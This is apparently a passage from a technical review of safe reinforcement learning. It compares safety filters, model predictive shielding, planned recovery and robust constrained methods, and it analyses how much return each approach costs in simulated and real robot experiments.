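| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| All three changes, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
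| All three changes, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Adding the filter to the policy trained without a violation penalty reduced its return by 10%. For policies trained with penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the reductions were 9%, 5% and 4%. Policies that had learned to avoid violations evidently needed less correction.

Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of the 21.9 points that the penalty-free policy lost. The best filtered policy still scored 14.9 points, or 6.5%, below the best unfiltered return of 229.0. The safety requirement explains part of this gap, because the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure of eight and a safe drone had to cut its corners. But a drone at the nearest permitted point would still earn at least 0.97 points per step. The limits on speed and angle, the filter's conservatism and imperfect learning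 may explain the rest.

With w at 0.1 or 1, the trained policies were almost useless without their filter. They relied on it far more than the Snake agents trained with a shield relied on theirs. With w at 10, the return was the same with and without the filter, but the drone still violated some constraints without it.

### Real flights

For the real flights, the Crazyflie had to complete a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375. The policies trained in a simulator that included the drone's own software. Each then flew five times behind the filter:

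| Training | Return | Input change | Violations in training | Time per training step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% | 14.4 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% | 14.2 ms |
| All three changes, w = 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9% | 16.4 ms |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% | 16.4 ms |
| All three changes, w = 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% | 16.1 ms |

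The best policy trained with the filter had a return 20% higher than the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, but only 1.4% (4.4 points) higher than the one trained with a plain violation penalty. This second difference is no bigger than the standard deviation of the penalty policy's return across its flights.

A better choice of penalty might have eliminated the lead. In simulation, a penalty of 1 gave the lowest return of the four penalty settings, and 0.1 gave the highest. Training with the filter beat the penalty of 1 by 7.5% and the penalty of 0.1 by 1.8%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not report flights with a penalty of 0.1.

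They also report no returns for real flights without the filter. The flight results therefore show how best to train an agent that will fly with a filter, but not how much the filter reduces return.

The clearer benefit is safety during training. With w = 1, the drone broke a constraint in 6.3% of training steps, less than half as often as with the plain penalty. A strict certificate would have allowed no violations, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed its limits at a penalty when it could find no safe plan, and they added random disturbances to the training. They also set the drone's bound on model error at 0.0515, below the largest measured error of 0.1267, because the measurements contained many outliers. A larger bound would have made the filter more cautious and might have lowered the return.

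In the drone's own simulator, filtering made each training step about 14% slower, increasing it from 14.4 ms to 16.4 ms. In the simpler simulator, where a step took 2.3 ms without the filter, training with all three changes made each step take about five times as long. The agents trained with filtered actions and safe resets needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, so in that simulator they would still have taken about twice as long. If the same reduction in steps held in the drone's own simulator, training there would take much less time with the filter than without it, because the filter slows each step less.

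The policy trained with the plain violation penalty had the smoothest flights, with an input change of 143.8, compared with 199.9 for the policy with the best return. Raising w from 1 to 10 reduced the input change to 154.0 and more than halved the violations in training, but it also lowered the return by 10.6 points.

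## Backup policies that stop the robot, and planned recovery

A predictive safety filter searches for a new safe plan at every step, which can take too long when a robot's motion is complicated. Model predictive shielding avoids this search by simulating a single backup policy, such as braking, that the designer supplies. This check is fast, but with a braking backup, the robot brakes whenever an action fails the check, even if it could have steered around the obstacle.

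### Checking that the brakes would still work

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, developed the method for robots with known, deterministic motion. At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It simulates the agent's proposed action to find the next state.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
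3. If the backup policy safely reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still, the next state is recoverable and the robot executes the agent's action.
4. If the simulation enters an unsafe state or runs out of steps, the robot executes the backup policy's action instead.

The agent regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes, so a robot that brakes for an obstacle need not stop completely.

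The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state. If the agent's action passes the shield's check, the next state is recoverable because that is what the shield checks. If the action fails the check, the backup policy takes one step along a path that leads to safety, so the next state is also recoverable. Computing time grows in proportion to N, and a shield that runs out of time can safely treat the state it is checking as unrecoverable.

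Bastani tested the shield on a cart that has to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The reward is the distance travelled. In runs of 200 steps, the learned policy was perfectly safe without a shield, but adding one reduced the distance. Because the policy was already safe, the loss came from the shield rejecting safe actions. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one remained safe.

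The backup policy also determines how far the robot can go. Bastani's backup policy has one part that brings the cart and pole to rest and another that holds them there. Without the first part, the cart barely moved, because it could never leave the small region where the second part works.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of what the backup policy loses, called recovery regret:

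RR = E[ b(s) × (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, backup action)) ]

The average is over the states s that the shielded agent visits, with later states given less weight by discounting. b(s) is 1 if the backup policy takes over in state s and 0 if not. V\*(s) is the best expected return from s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. Their difference is the return lost by a single backup action.

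The same intervention rate can go with very different regret. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and the shield replaces 10 of its first 100 actions with braking. Ignoring discounting, the result depends on why the robot had to brake:

| Situation | Best response | Points lost per backup action | Intervention rate | Recovery regret | Points lost in 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
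| Forklift crossing ahead | Brake | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Pillar in an open hall | Steer round it | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 20 |
| Gate about to close | Drive through | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 50 |

If the agent commanded full speed each time, the average size of the correction would be the same in all three cases too.

Recovery regret, like the intervention rate, covers only the steps on which the backup policy acts, so it does not measure any effect the shield has on what the agent learns.

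### Planning the way out

Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) is Banerjee and colleagues' remedy. It uses the same check as model predictive shielding (MPS), but when an action fails, a planner looks for a better way to recover than braking. It searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original backup policy. Q is the agent's learned estimate of the return after the plan ends, so even a short plan can take distant consequences into account. The robot executes the first action and repeats the check at the next step. If the planner finds no plan, the backup policy takes over.

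During training, the agent learns from the results of the planned actions and receives a large penalty for each proposal that fails the check. The penalty alone gives it a reason to rely on the shield less often.

Planned recovery doesn't change the best policy that the shield allows. Under both methods, every action the robot executes leads to a recoverable state, and the agent could have proposed that action itself. The loss from conservatism is therefore the same with either shield, and any difference in return comes from the third gap, learning and interaction.

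### Where the gain appears

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS on 13 benchmarks, using five-step plans and five random seeds. Five benchmarks have a static environment. The other eight consist of four tasks with moving obstacles or rotating gates, each run with two different robots. One robot can accelerate in any direction, and the other has two driven wheels. The baselines were MPS, REVEL (another certified method), CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3, a standard algorithm trained here with a penalty for unsafe steps.

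The headline result is that DMPS invoked the shield 76% less often than MPS, the next best method, and achieved 29% higher return. The table shows the average shield invocations and return per episode for the finished policies:

| Task | Invocations, MPS | Invocations, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle beside the route | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| Obstacle on the route | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
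| Mountain car | 0 | 0 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Road in two dimensions | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Moving obstacles, free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Single gate, free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Single gate, wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Double gate, free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Double gate, wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
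| Thick double gate, free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Thick double gate, wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The 76% agrees with the table, which gives averages of about 21 and 90 invocations over the eight moving tasks, although the paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1. The 29% uses an unusual denominator. Returns summed over all 13 tasks are 276 for DMPS and 197 for MPS, and the 29% is the difference divided by the DMPS total. An increase is usually calculated relative to the lower starting figure, here the MPS total, which gives 41%. Both percentages are based on sums of returns from tasks with unrelated reward scales.

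Four tasks account for 93% of the difference between DMPS and MPS: the two static obstacle tasks and, with the free robot, the moving obstacles and thick double gate tasks. DMPS has no advantage on either road task. On the single gate, its advantage is at most 0.1, even though it invokes the shield less than half as often as MPS with the wheeled robot. MPS does better by 3.9 points on the mountain car.

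The two largest gains are on tasks where neither method's trained policy invokes the shield. Both methods have zero recovery regret on these tasks, yet their returns differ by 24 points on one and 22 on the other, so the difference must have arisen during training. In one of these tasks, the obstacle isn't on the direct route to the goal and matters only while the agent is exploring. MPS's return on that task had a standard deviation of 47.9 across the five seeds, so one or two failed runs might explain much of the gap.

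The same task shows that the safety requirement need not lower the score. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TD3 and DMPS all scored about 33 without a violation. With the obstacle on the route, CPO scored 33.0 and DMPS scored 20.2, but CPO had about 0.9 violations per episode.

The thick double gate shows how braking can interfere with learning. The goal lies behind two rotating walls, each with a small opening. Whenever the robot tried to enter the first opening, the MPS shield pushed it back out, and by the end of training most runs still couldn't get past the first wall. MPS invocations often increased during training because the agent took more direct routes and ran into the walls more often. The DMPS planner took the robot through the opening, so the agent could learn from the area beyond it. Early in training, the robot sometimes got stuck between the walls because the agent's value estimates were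 too poor to guide the planner.

CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3 had negative returns on all eight moving tasks. Banerjee and colleagues explain that harsh penalties taught these agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. The results therefore don't show how much return a good unconstrained agent could earn on these tasks, or how much of it DMPS gives up.

### REVEL as a baseline

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which pairs a neural network with a much simpler backup policy that a computer can prove safe. To avoid the limits of a fixed shield, REVEL trains a new backup policy to imitate the network as it improves, and proves that policy safe too.

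In the REVEL paper's own experiments, REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four of ten benchmarks, two of them by a wide margin. CPO and DDPG each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten. But on eight benchmarks, computing new shields took an average of 87% of REVEL's training time.

Banerjee and colleagues ran REVEL only on the five static tasks, because it needs a model of the environment's worst-case behaviour, which is hard to write for moving obstacles. REVEL's returns ranged from −41.6 to 11.4. It scored lower than MPS on four tasks and higher on the one with the obstacle on the route, where its return was 9.3. Banerjee and colleagues had replaced the reward functions from the REVEL experiments with more standard ones, so these scores don't show how the two methods would compare on REVEL's original tasks.

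### What deeper planning buys

Banerjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited search effort, DMPS's recovery regret is at most of order γⁿ, provided that rewards are bounded, the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and the learned value function is continuous. The main step is a bound on the return lost by each planned action a:

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε

Here B is the largest error in the agent's value estimates for states it can reach in n steps, and ε is how far the planner falls short of the best plan under its own objective. The model is exact, so the rewards within the plan are too, and the only error besides ε comes from the value estimate at the end. The factor of 2 appears because that estimate can be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

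With a discount factor of 0.99, γ⁵ is 0.95, so planning five steps ahead tightens the bound by only 5%. Halving the bound takes 69 steps. At short horizons, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on how accurate the value estimates are. The proof also assumes that the optimal path stays within recoverable states, because the planner considers only those. It doesn't cover the return lost when the planner excludes a state from which steering could have saved the robot but braking could not.

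In practice, planning a few steps ahead made a larger difference than the bound suggests. Banerjee and colleagues tried horizons of one, five and nine steps on the thick double gate with the free robot. Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five. Learning was faster with nine steps than with five, but final performance was the same.

With five-step plans, the planner examined about 1,000 states and took 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. A robot that acts ten times a second would need the planner to run at least four times faster. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so it could be made faster, but the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

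### Recovery with a learned model

DMPS needs a perfect model of how the robot moves. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that, like MPS and its robust version, it also needs a description of the safe states. The shield in Goodall's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) still needs that description, but it doesn't need a perfect model. It learns the robot's motion with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a range of uncertainty to each prediction.

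For each of the next N steps, the shield computes a region that should contain the robot under the backup policy, rather than simulating a single path. All these regions must lie in the safe set, and the last must lie where the backup policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The certificate holds only with high probability. For example, a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps.

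In the experiments, all three shields were perfectly safe at the end of training. These are the returns on six of the ten tasks, with CPO's safety probability in brackets:

| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving cart with pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) |
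| Obstacle on the route | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) |

Goodall reports that the new shield had the highest return of the perfectly safe methods on seven of the ten tasks. Two of the seven are ties, and on three obstacle tasks its lead over DMPS is smaller than the standard errors. But MPS and DMPS had exact models and no noise, while the new shield had to learn its model in a noisy environment. The new shield allowed some violations early in training, before its model was accurate enough.

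In the tied results for the hopping robot, the robot stayed in place. The shield replaced all of the agent's actions, and the return of 1,000 came entirely from the bonus of 1 point per step for staying upright. The region where the backup controller could keep the robot balanced was so small that almost every state the robot encountered counted as unrecoverable.

Even a backup policy that works can be unnecessarily cautious. In the obstacle tasks, Goodall's backup policy brakes in proportion to speed. With the constants given for the task with an obstacle on the route, and ignoring disturbances, the robot needs about 0.77 units to stop from top speed, compared with about 0.29 if it braked as hard as its controls allow. The obstacle is only 1 unit wide, so the gentler braking rules out a large area of safe approaches.

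A longer lookahead makes this recovery shield less conservative, because the backup policy has more time to reach safety. In the gravity task that Brorholt and colleagues studied, a longer lookahead lowered the reward. Their shield doesn't account for dangers beyond its horizon, while a recovery shield rejects any action from which the backup policy can't reach safety in time. Goodall finds that increasing the lookahead N usually stops helping after a certain point.

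Computing time still grows with the length of the lookahead, however. In a timing test on the cart and pole, choosing an action took 0.75 seconds with a lookahead of 5 steps and 6.5 seconds with 100. Checking 5,000 random simulations instead took 116 seconds at 100 steps, and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 46,000 simulations.

### Learning the backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup policy to be as safe as possible. A safer backup policy can recover from more states, so the shield can allow more of the agent's actions. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates risk for the agent and backup policy combined, which Goodall and Belardinelli say can lead to unnecessary interventions.

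They compared RECREG with the shield from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which divides the remaining permitted risk among possible next states. Both methods knew the true transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG, return / safety | Probabilistic shield, return / safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −26.0 / 99.0% |
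| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 / 100% | 0.93 / 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 19.0 / 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.966 / 99.3% |

RECREG achieved a higher return than the probabilistic shield on all four tasks. In theory, the probabilistic shield loses less return to excess caution, because it preserves the best policy within the overall risk limit, while RECREG limits the risk at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute RECREG's advantage to the probabilistic shield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. In media streaming, RECREG may also have gained some of its advantage by taking more risk, since its agent failed in 4.9% of episodes, compared with 1.0% for the probabilistic shield's agent.

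## Robust formulations: paying on the nominal model for safety on others

RECREG and the probabilistic shield both had the true transition probabilities of their tasks. A real robot rarely matches its model so closely, because motors wear, loads change and floors get wet. Robust methods are designed for a set of models instead of only the nominal model, which is the designer's best estimate. They often give up return on the nominal model to do better on the others, so the reported loss depends on which model the test uses.

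### The worst model in the set

Let M be the set of models, and let R(π, m) and C(π, m) be the average return and cost of a policy π in model m. The robust version of the constrained problem is:

maximise min R(π, m) subject to max C(π, m′) ≤ d

The minimum and the maximum are each taken over all models in M, and they can occur at different models. For a delivery robot, a heavy load might reduce return the most while a wet floor causes the most collisions.

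Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, study this problem and a variant that keeps the worst-case limit on cost but maximises return on the nominal model alone. With perfect training and the nominal model in the set, the variant splits the nominal loss in two. All the returns here are on the nominal model:

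R(nominal) − R(fully robust) = [R(nominal) − R(robust constraint)] + [R(robust constraint) − R(fully robust)]

Neither bracket can be negative. The left one is the return lost by keeping cost within budget on the other models, and the right one is the return lost by also protecting the worst-case return.

Robust training of this kind changes what the agent learns, but nothing checks the finished policy's actions. A safety layer with a robust certificate checks each action against every model in the set, while the agent may still train for nominal return. If the nominal model is correct, the layer's extra caution counts as conservatism. When the layer certifies for weak braking, the robot with 4 m of foresight loses 10.4 s on a dry floor but no time on a floor so wet that going faster would be unsafe.

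### One pair of policies, two verdicts

Suppose policy N returns 100 on the nominal model and 40 on a perturbed one, while the robust policy R returns 85 and 75. On the nominal model, robustness lowers return by 15%. If the perturbed model applies with probability p, the average returns are:

N: 100 − 60p

R: 85 − 10p

The two are equal at p = 0.3, and R is better above that.

| Share of tests on the perturbed model | N | R | R compared with N |
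| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 85 | −15% |
| 10% | 94 | 84 | −11% |
| 30% | 82 | 82 | 0% |
| 50% | 70 | 80 | +14% |
| 100% | 40 | 75 | +88% |

The policies are the same in every row. An experimenter who tests on ten perturbed models and averages the results in effect sets p to 1, whether or not a real robot would ever meet those conditions.

Counting unsafe steps can also change which policy is preferable. Suppose N averages 20 unsafe steps on the nominal model and 60 on the perturbed one, with a budget of 25. N's overall average exceeds the budget once p is above 0.125, although its average return is still higher than R's until p reaches 0.3. Under a robust constraint, N fails at any p, because the limit applies to each model separately and N exceeds it on the perturbed one.

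### Robust training on six tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues tested their objectives on six simulated tasks. In three, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and the experimenters vary the cart's damping, the joint's damping or the pole's mass. In two others, a two-legged walker has a longer torso or shorter thighs, and in the last, a four-legged robot has longer shins. Each task also has a constraint, such as a limit on how often the joints move too fast.

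During training, the agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the simulator also computes where the same action would have led under the perturbed models in the training set. A fully robust agent learns from the lowest estimated return and the highest estimated cost among these outcomes. The trained policies were then tested on nine or ten models per task that were not in the training set.

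The table shows averages over all these test models for two standard learning algorithms. The highest possible return is 1,000. Overshoot is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and is zero for a policy that meets the limit.

| Training | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
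| Robust constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for a robust return barely changed the overshoot, so safety on other models also required a robust constraint. With both forms of robustness, return was 9% higher than without robustness for D4PG and 26% higher for DMPO. The 9% difference is smaller than the standard deviations that Mankowitz and colleagues report.

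Robustness doesn't seem to reduce performance here, but none of the test models is the nominal one. The table corresponds to the bottom row of the two-policy example, where the robust policy should perform better.

The remaining overshoot is also hard to interpret because the averages combine violations inside the range that the agents trained for, where a robust constraint should hold, with violations outside it, where the objective provides no guarantee. On two tasks, every test model lay outside that range. The walker's torso, for instance, measured 0.30 to 0.34 in training and 0.42 to 0.57 in the tests.

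Mankowitz and colleagues show nominal performance only as learning curves. On the walker with shorter thighs, the agents with a robust constraint ended well below the cost limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign of possible over-caution. The cause is probably the penalty weight, which follows the worst estimated cost in the set and stayed above zero even after the agents had met the limit on the nominal model. The agents probably lost some return, because return rose with cost in the penalty sweeps by Spoor and colleagues, although unused budget alone doesn't prove a loss.

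A softer objective replaces the worst-case return with the average over the set. With D4PG, it reached a return of 723, close to the 734 of the fully robust version, but it did worse when perturbations were large. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, had earlier tested worst-case and average objectives without constraints, and both beat non-robust training in nine perturbed domains.

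### An advantage that shrinks

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of robust methods shrank as the perturbation grew. If robustness purely traded nominal return for perturbed return, that advantage would grow instead. The study trained 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, from the same nominal task specifications, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 perturbations, such as changed friction, sensor noise and delayed actions. Scores run from 0 to 100 between two reference returns for each task.

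The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of perturbation and by 5.1 at the strongest, with both groups scoring lower as the perturbations grew. The strongest perturbations may have been beyond what the robust methods were designed to handle. The two groups also contain different mixes of underlying learning algorithms, and Chen and colleagues note that the gains partly reflect the strength of the underlying learner. A pooled lead of 10 points therefore isn't evidence that a given agent can be made robust without lowering its score.

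Their test with a robot arm that opens a drawer is more direct. One agent used domain randomisation, which varies the physics between training episodes, but had no cost constraint. Another, SPiDR, also trained on varied physics and added a penalty to the cost wherever its models disagreed about the next state. Both reached 99.6% on task performance, so the robust constraint had no visible effect on performance here. SPiDR kept 84% of its episodes within the cost budget, while the other agent kept none. SPiDR still fell well short of a certificate, since 16% of its episodes exceeded the budget.

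Return during training is also a poor measure of the loss. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any single step rather than the total. On a simulated running robot, its robust agent earned lower returns than its competitors during training. It trained under perturbed dynamics and at least one competitor did not, so the gap in returns partly reflects different training environments. When all four methods were tested under a somewhat milder perturbation than the robust agent had trained with, the robust agent earned the highest return and stayed within its cost limit.

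*CBF-RL* (2025) reports tests with and without randomised dynamics. An agent trained with a barrier filter and a matching safety reward reached its goal in both conditions, even after the experimenters removed the filter. An agent trained with the filter alone did well only while the filter was active.

### A shield that allows for noise

Model predictive shielding checks whether a backup policy could still stop the robot, but it simulates only one future, so it can approve an action that leads to a collision when the wind gusts. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) simulates the backup policy many times with random disturbances and fits a box around the simulated states at each time step. The shield approves an action only if every box lies in the safe region and the last box lies where a simple controller can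 hold the robot.

The experiments used a cart with a pole and two kinds of vehicle that must avoid randomly placed obstacles. The robust shield was safe in every trial, while the ordinary shield was only slightly safer than no shield. On the hardest task, where the vehicle has to steer like a car, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20% compared with the unshielded policy. The reduction was smaller on the other tasks.

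All the policies faced noise during the tests, so the 20% isn't a loss on the nominal model. Some of the blocked actions would have led to collisions. Li and Bastani report safety and goal-reaching separately. If some unshielded vehicles reached the goal after a violation, the loss in safe arrivals would be smaller than 20%.

A second robust shield, which plans its recovery with a linear approximation of the robot's motion, was just as safe, but it reached the goal much less often on the two tasks with nonlinear motion and used its backup controller more. Both shields faced the same disturbances, so the difference comes from the cruder recovery plan, not the amount of noise they had to allow for.

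The formal guarantee behind these results is weaker than the perfect safety record suggests. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that a box contains at least a share 1 − ε of the possible states, the shield needs N simulations, where

N ≥ [n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)] / ε²

and n is the number of state variables. With four variables, the 1,500 simulations used in the experiments and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.16. The errors add up over time, so after seven steps the bound on the whole path is empty. To save time, Li and Bastani also computed the boxes from one starting state and reused them elsewhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. A shield with enough simulations for a strong guarantee might have wider boxes and reach the goal less often.

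### Shields from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a robust shield for agents that learn only from recorded data. The possible transitions and the unsafe states are known, but the transition probabilities have to be estimated. The shield allows an action if the agent can still reach its target safely with a high enough probability under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data.

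How cautious the shield is depends on the amount of data. If an action appears N times in the data, the interval around each of its outcome probabilities extends

√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

to either side, where δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. On a grid with 64 cells, four actions and three outcomes per action, an overall error of 10% leaves each of the 768 transitions a δ of about 0.00013. After 100 observations of an action, the estimate could still be wrong by 22 percentage points. After 10,000, the margin is 2.2 points.

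Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two existing methods that improve on the policy that collected the data. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks and reported both the average return and the average of the worst ten runs:

| Data | Average return | Worst 1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | Higher with the shield | Higher with the shield, usually by more |
| Much | About the same | Generally higher with the shield |

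The effect was largest in a small version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

These comparisons don't show how much return the agent loses because the shield has to guard against false models. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Their return was just above zero, far below the best possible. It was still higher than that of the unshielded agents, which didn't reach the goal either and sometimes fell in. The right baseline for measuring the loss from guarding against false models would be a shield with the true probabilities, like the oracle shield that Brorholt and colleagues used in the gravity task.

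All four benchmarks also give a negative reward for unsafe states, so preventing failures directly raises the return, as in the Pac-Man experiments. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield could block an action with a high reward and a small risk.

A fallback rule also complicates the results with little data. When no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. This makes it possible to report a return for every dataset size, unlike in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, but the threshold isn't met in those states.

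In some benchmarks, the policy that had collected the data earned a lower return behind a shield built from more data. The safety threshold stayed fixed while the intervals narrowed, so the shield allowed more of that policy's risky actions.

### Robust barrier filters

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, report returns for a barrier filter that guards against every disturbance within an estimated range. They trained agents among one set of obstacles and then tested them on 200 other layouts. The reference agent trained with no obstacles and no filter:

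| Training | Wheeled robot, return | Goal reached | Drone, return | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No obstacles or filter | 7.0 | 81% | 12.0 | 87% |
| Robust filter | 3.2 | 17% | 9.5 | 52% |
| Robust filter, modular learning | 6.2 | 63% | 10.7 | 69% |

The wheeled robot's return was 54% lower with the robust filter. Modular learning, which ignores the filter's future corrections when it estimates later rewards, reduced the loss to 12% with the same kind of filter. Most of the loss therefore came from the agent having learned to avoid places where obstacles stood during training. Emam and colleagues didn't include a non-robust filter, so even the 12% doesn't measure the return lost by allowing for disturbances.

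*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) compares two robust filters. The first learns the disturbance with a Gaussian process, as in the earlier car-following experiments. The second estimates the current disturbance from the latest prediction error and guards only against the error in that estimate. On a simulated drone, training with the second filter produced a good policy in under 2,000 episodes. In most runs, training with the first filter didn't produce an equally good policy in 6,000 episodes.

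The learned-model filter was also less safe, so greater caution can't fully explain the gap. It had violations in 91% of the first 500 episodes, compared with 16% for the other filter. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan argue that the learned model's error range was too narrow when data were scarce. Their own filter lost its formal guarantee on the drone because they couldn't verify its barrier function under the motors' thrust limits.

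A robust filter can also be more cautious than its set of disturbances requires. Many filters subtract an allowance from the barrier condition to cover the worst effect of a disturbance. If the allowance is a loose upper bound, the filter rejects actions that would be safe under every disturbance in the set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a neural network to estimate the worst outcome of each action directly. On a pendulum, the resulting safe set was nearly the largest possible and much larger than those of two hand-designed barriers, yet all three filters were safe in every test.

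Oh and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated four-legged robot while an opponent, trained to make it fall, pushed it with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38% with a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback policy, and in 16% with no filter. They measured the effect on performance by how much each filter changed the robot's commands. The new filter made much smaller changes, and the robot walked steadily, while the switching filter often kept it from making progress. They don't report return or any trials without pushes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new filter would slow an undisturbed robot.

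## Training inside a filter: the proof that no return need be lost

Oh and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained behind a sufficiently permissive safety filter can match the best safe policy. The proof challenges many researchers' belief that a filter disturbs an agent's learning and limits the return it can finally reach.

### The nearest safe action

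*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), one of the works they cite for the belief, makes a narrower claim. It studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and points out that this isn't always the best safe action.

Suppose a robot is heading for a patch of wet floor that it must avoid. It can avoid the patch by steering at least 10° left, which leads to a long detour, or at least 15° right, which is almost as quick as driving straight.

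| Training | Proposed action | Executed action | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, then or later | Straight on | Straight on | 10 (unsafe) |
| No filter, but one added afterwards | Straight on | 10° left | 6 |
| With the filter | 15° right | 15° right | 9 |

The safety requirement accounts for 1 lost point. Adding the filter after training loses another 3, because the agent has never experienced the detour that follows when it proposes to drive straight. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to propose the right turn.

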